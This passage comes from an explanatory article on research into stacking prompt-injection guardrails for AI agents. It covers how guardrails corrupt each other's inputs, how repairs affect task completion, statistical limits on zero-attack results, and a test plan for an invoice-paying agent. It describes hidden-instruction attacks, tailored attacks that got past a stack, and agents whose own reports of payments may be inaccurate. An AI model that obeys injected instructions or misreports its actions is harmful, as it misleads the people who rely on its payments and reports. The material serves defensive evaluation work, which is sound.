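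That share comes from one stack, which the researchers chose because it failed so badly. In a stack that mostly works, single guardrails might cause a larger share of the failures. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and don't report how often they agreed at first.

The team then studied individual tasks with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found three recurring problems.

A guardrail can remove information that the task or a later guardrail needs. One Slack task requires the agent to post an exact sentence. A guardrail that paraphrases text to weaken any hidden instructions also reworded the user's sentence, so the agent posted the new wording to the right channel and failed the task. Similarly, a paraphraser could turn the finance manager's "invoices under £2,000" into "small invoices", and a later check would no longer have the limit.

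In a related case, TaskShield blocked a message because it hadn't received the membership lists that justified the choice of channel. Supplying the lists fixed the problem. But TaskShield made the same mistake when it ran alone, so the problem came more from missing inputs than from a clash between guardrails.

Running guardrails in the wrong order can corrupt text the agent needs. Spotlighting adds eight-character markers to text, and CommandSans ignores any text shorter than eight characters. One task asks the agent to copy the title "Help me" into a file. With Spotlighting first, the markers made the title long enough for CommandSans to process, and it removed "Help" as an instruction, so the agent wrote only "me". When CommandSans ran first, it skipped the short title, and the agent copied it correctly in all four runs. A supplier with a short name that reads like a command could lose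 part of its name in the same way, and a lookup would then find no record.

**Over-broad scope.** Spotlighting also added its marker to a file's ID, "3". The agent passed the altered ID to a file tool, which reported that no such file existed. Exempting IDs from marking fixed this. For the invoice agent, a marker inside an account number would cause the lookup to reject a genuine payment.

Guardrails can also damage text that other guardrails add. In a banking task, one guardrail added a reminder of the user's request to each tool result, and CommandSans removed the reminder from all 13 results. Kim and colleagues had warned of this kind of damage.

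### What the repairs achieved

Chen and colleagues repaired three stacks by preserving information as it passed from one guardrail to the next. For the four-guardrail stack, they recorded where each piece of cleaned text had come from. Completion of benign tasks rose from 5.0% to 35.0%, and still no standard attack succeeded. The share of attacked runs with a possible outside change rose from 0.0% to 12.5%, as one would expect from an agent that was completing more tasks.

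The repaired stack still completed fewer tasks than any of its four guardrails did alone. The other two repairs increased the number of benign tasks completed by only three and one out of 40, differences that could be due to chance.

The team also turned its findings into 11 rules, such as keeping the user's original request available at every decision and protecting IDs from rewriting. A coding agent, Codex, then repaired six pairs that had not been used to develop the rules. Before the repairs, the agents completed 66.7% of benign tasks. Repairs based only on the guardrails' source code raised this to 85.4%, and repairs with the rules raised it to 100%. The two kinds of repair differed by six tasks.

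No attack succeeded against the unrepaired pairs or in the scored runs of the repaired ones, so this test could show that a repair had weakened security but not that it had improved it. Some repairs did harm. One pair completed every benign task before Codex repaired it using only the source code, but only 71.4% afterwards. A team should therefore rerun the full set of tests after a repair, including attacks tailored to the new version.

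### What zero successful attacks can support

Suppose a team observes no successful attacks in *n* independent runs. By the Wilson method, which Chen and colleagues use, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is:

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z*² ≈ 3.84

This gives 8.8% for 40 runs and 1.6% for 240 runs. The 240 attacked runs probably cover the same 40 tasks with six different wordings, so they provide less information than 240 unrelated attacks would. The appropriate upper limit for a 0% result in this experiment is therefore between those two figures.

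The lighter pair's 0.4% and the larger stack's 0.0% differ by one successful attack in 240 runs, which is no real evidence that the larger stack is more secure.

The evidence on the four-guardrail stack is weaker than even the 240 runs suggest. The agent completed only 17 of those tasks, and it made no call in any of them that could change anything outside itself. The runs therefore can't show what the stack does when an agent is about to make a payment.

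The confidence interval also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. The upper limit on the success rate of standard attacks may have been as low as 1.6%, but the tailored attacks succeeded 8% of the time against the same stack. Testing more standard attacks would not show how often an attacker who studies the guardrails would succeed.

### A test procedure for the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice agent has four guardrails. A scanner removes instructions from emails, and a marker labels emailed text as untrusted. A language model reviews proposed payments, and the account lookup compares each payment with the supplier records. The company could test them as follows:

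1. **Build a copy of the agent** with a simulated mailbox, supplier records and bank. Count payments in the simulated bank's ledger, because the agent's own report may be wrong.
2. **Collect genuine and fraudulent invoices.** The genuine ones should include awkward cases, such as short supplier names, polite requests to quote a reference, and a supplier that really has changed banks. The frauds should include hidden instructions, false account numbers with no instruction, and repeats of invoices the company has already paid.
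3. **Test the unprotected agent and each guardrail alone,** using the same invoices throughout.
4. **Test every subset, and every order that could matter.** Four guardrails give 16 subsets, counting the empty one. The scanner and the marker both change the text of emails, so the four subsets that contain both need a second run with the order reversed. The reviewer and the lookup only return verdicts, and if either can refuse a payment, their order mainly affects cost. The total is 20 configurations.
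5. **Record the important values at every handoff:** the manager's request and each invoice's payee, account, amount and number. Any value that changes on the way from the email to `pay` points to the guardrail responsible.
6. **Attack the most promising stacks.** People who know the guardrails and their order should try to defeat the whole stack inside the simulation, with several attempts and feedback on each. They should replay successful attacks on the unprotected agent to see what the guardrails contributed.
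7. **Confirm the choice on fresh invoices,** and repeat the tests whenever the model, a guardrail or the order changes.

For each configuration, the company should report the number of genuine invoices paid correctly, genuine invoices held, fraudulent invoices paid, and held invoices missing from the agent's report.

With 40 genuine and 40 fraudulent invoices, steps 3 and 4 take 1,600 runs. Those are enough to find a stack that stops the agent from working, but far too few to choose between stacks that let through 0% and 2% of frauds. To bring the Wilson limit down to 1% for the final choice, the company would need about 380 different fraudulent invoices, with none of them paid.

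Chen and colleagues' results are weak evidence of how often an account lookup fails in a stack, because none of their 13 guardrails compares a payment with trusted records. A few tests of the lookup's code are enough to check the comparison itself. Combined tests can reveal whether the other guardrails corrupt the values the lookup receives. If the marker alters an account number, the lookup will hold a genuine payment. If the scanner cuts part of a supplier's name and the remainder matches another supplier, the agent may pay the wrong company. The lookup will approve that payment because the account belongs to the payee named in the call.
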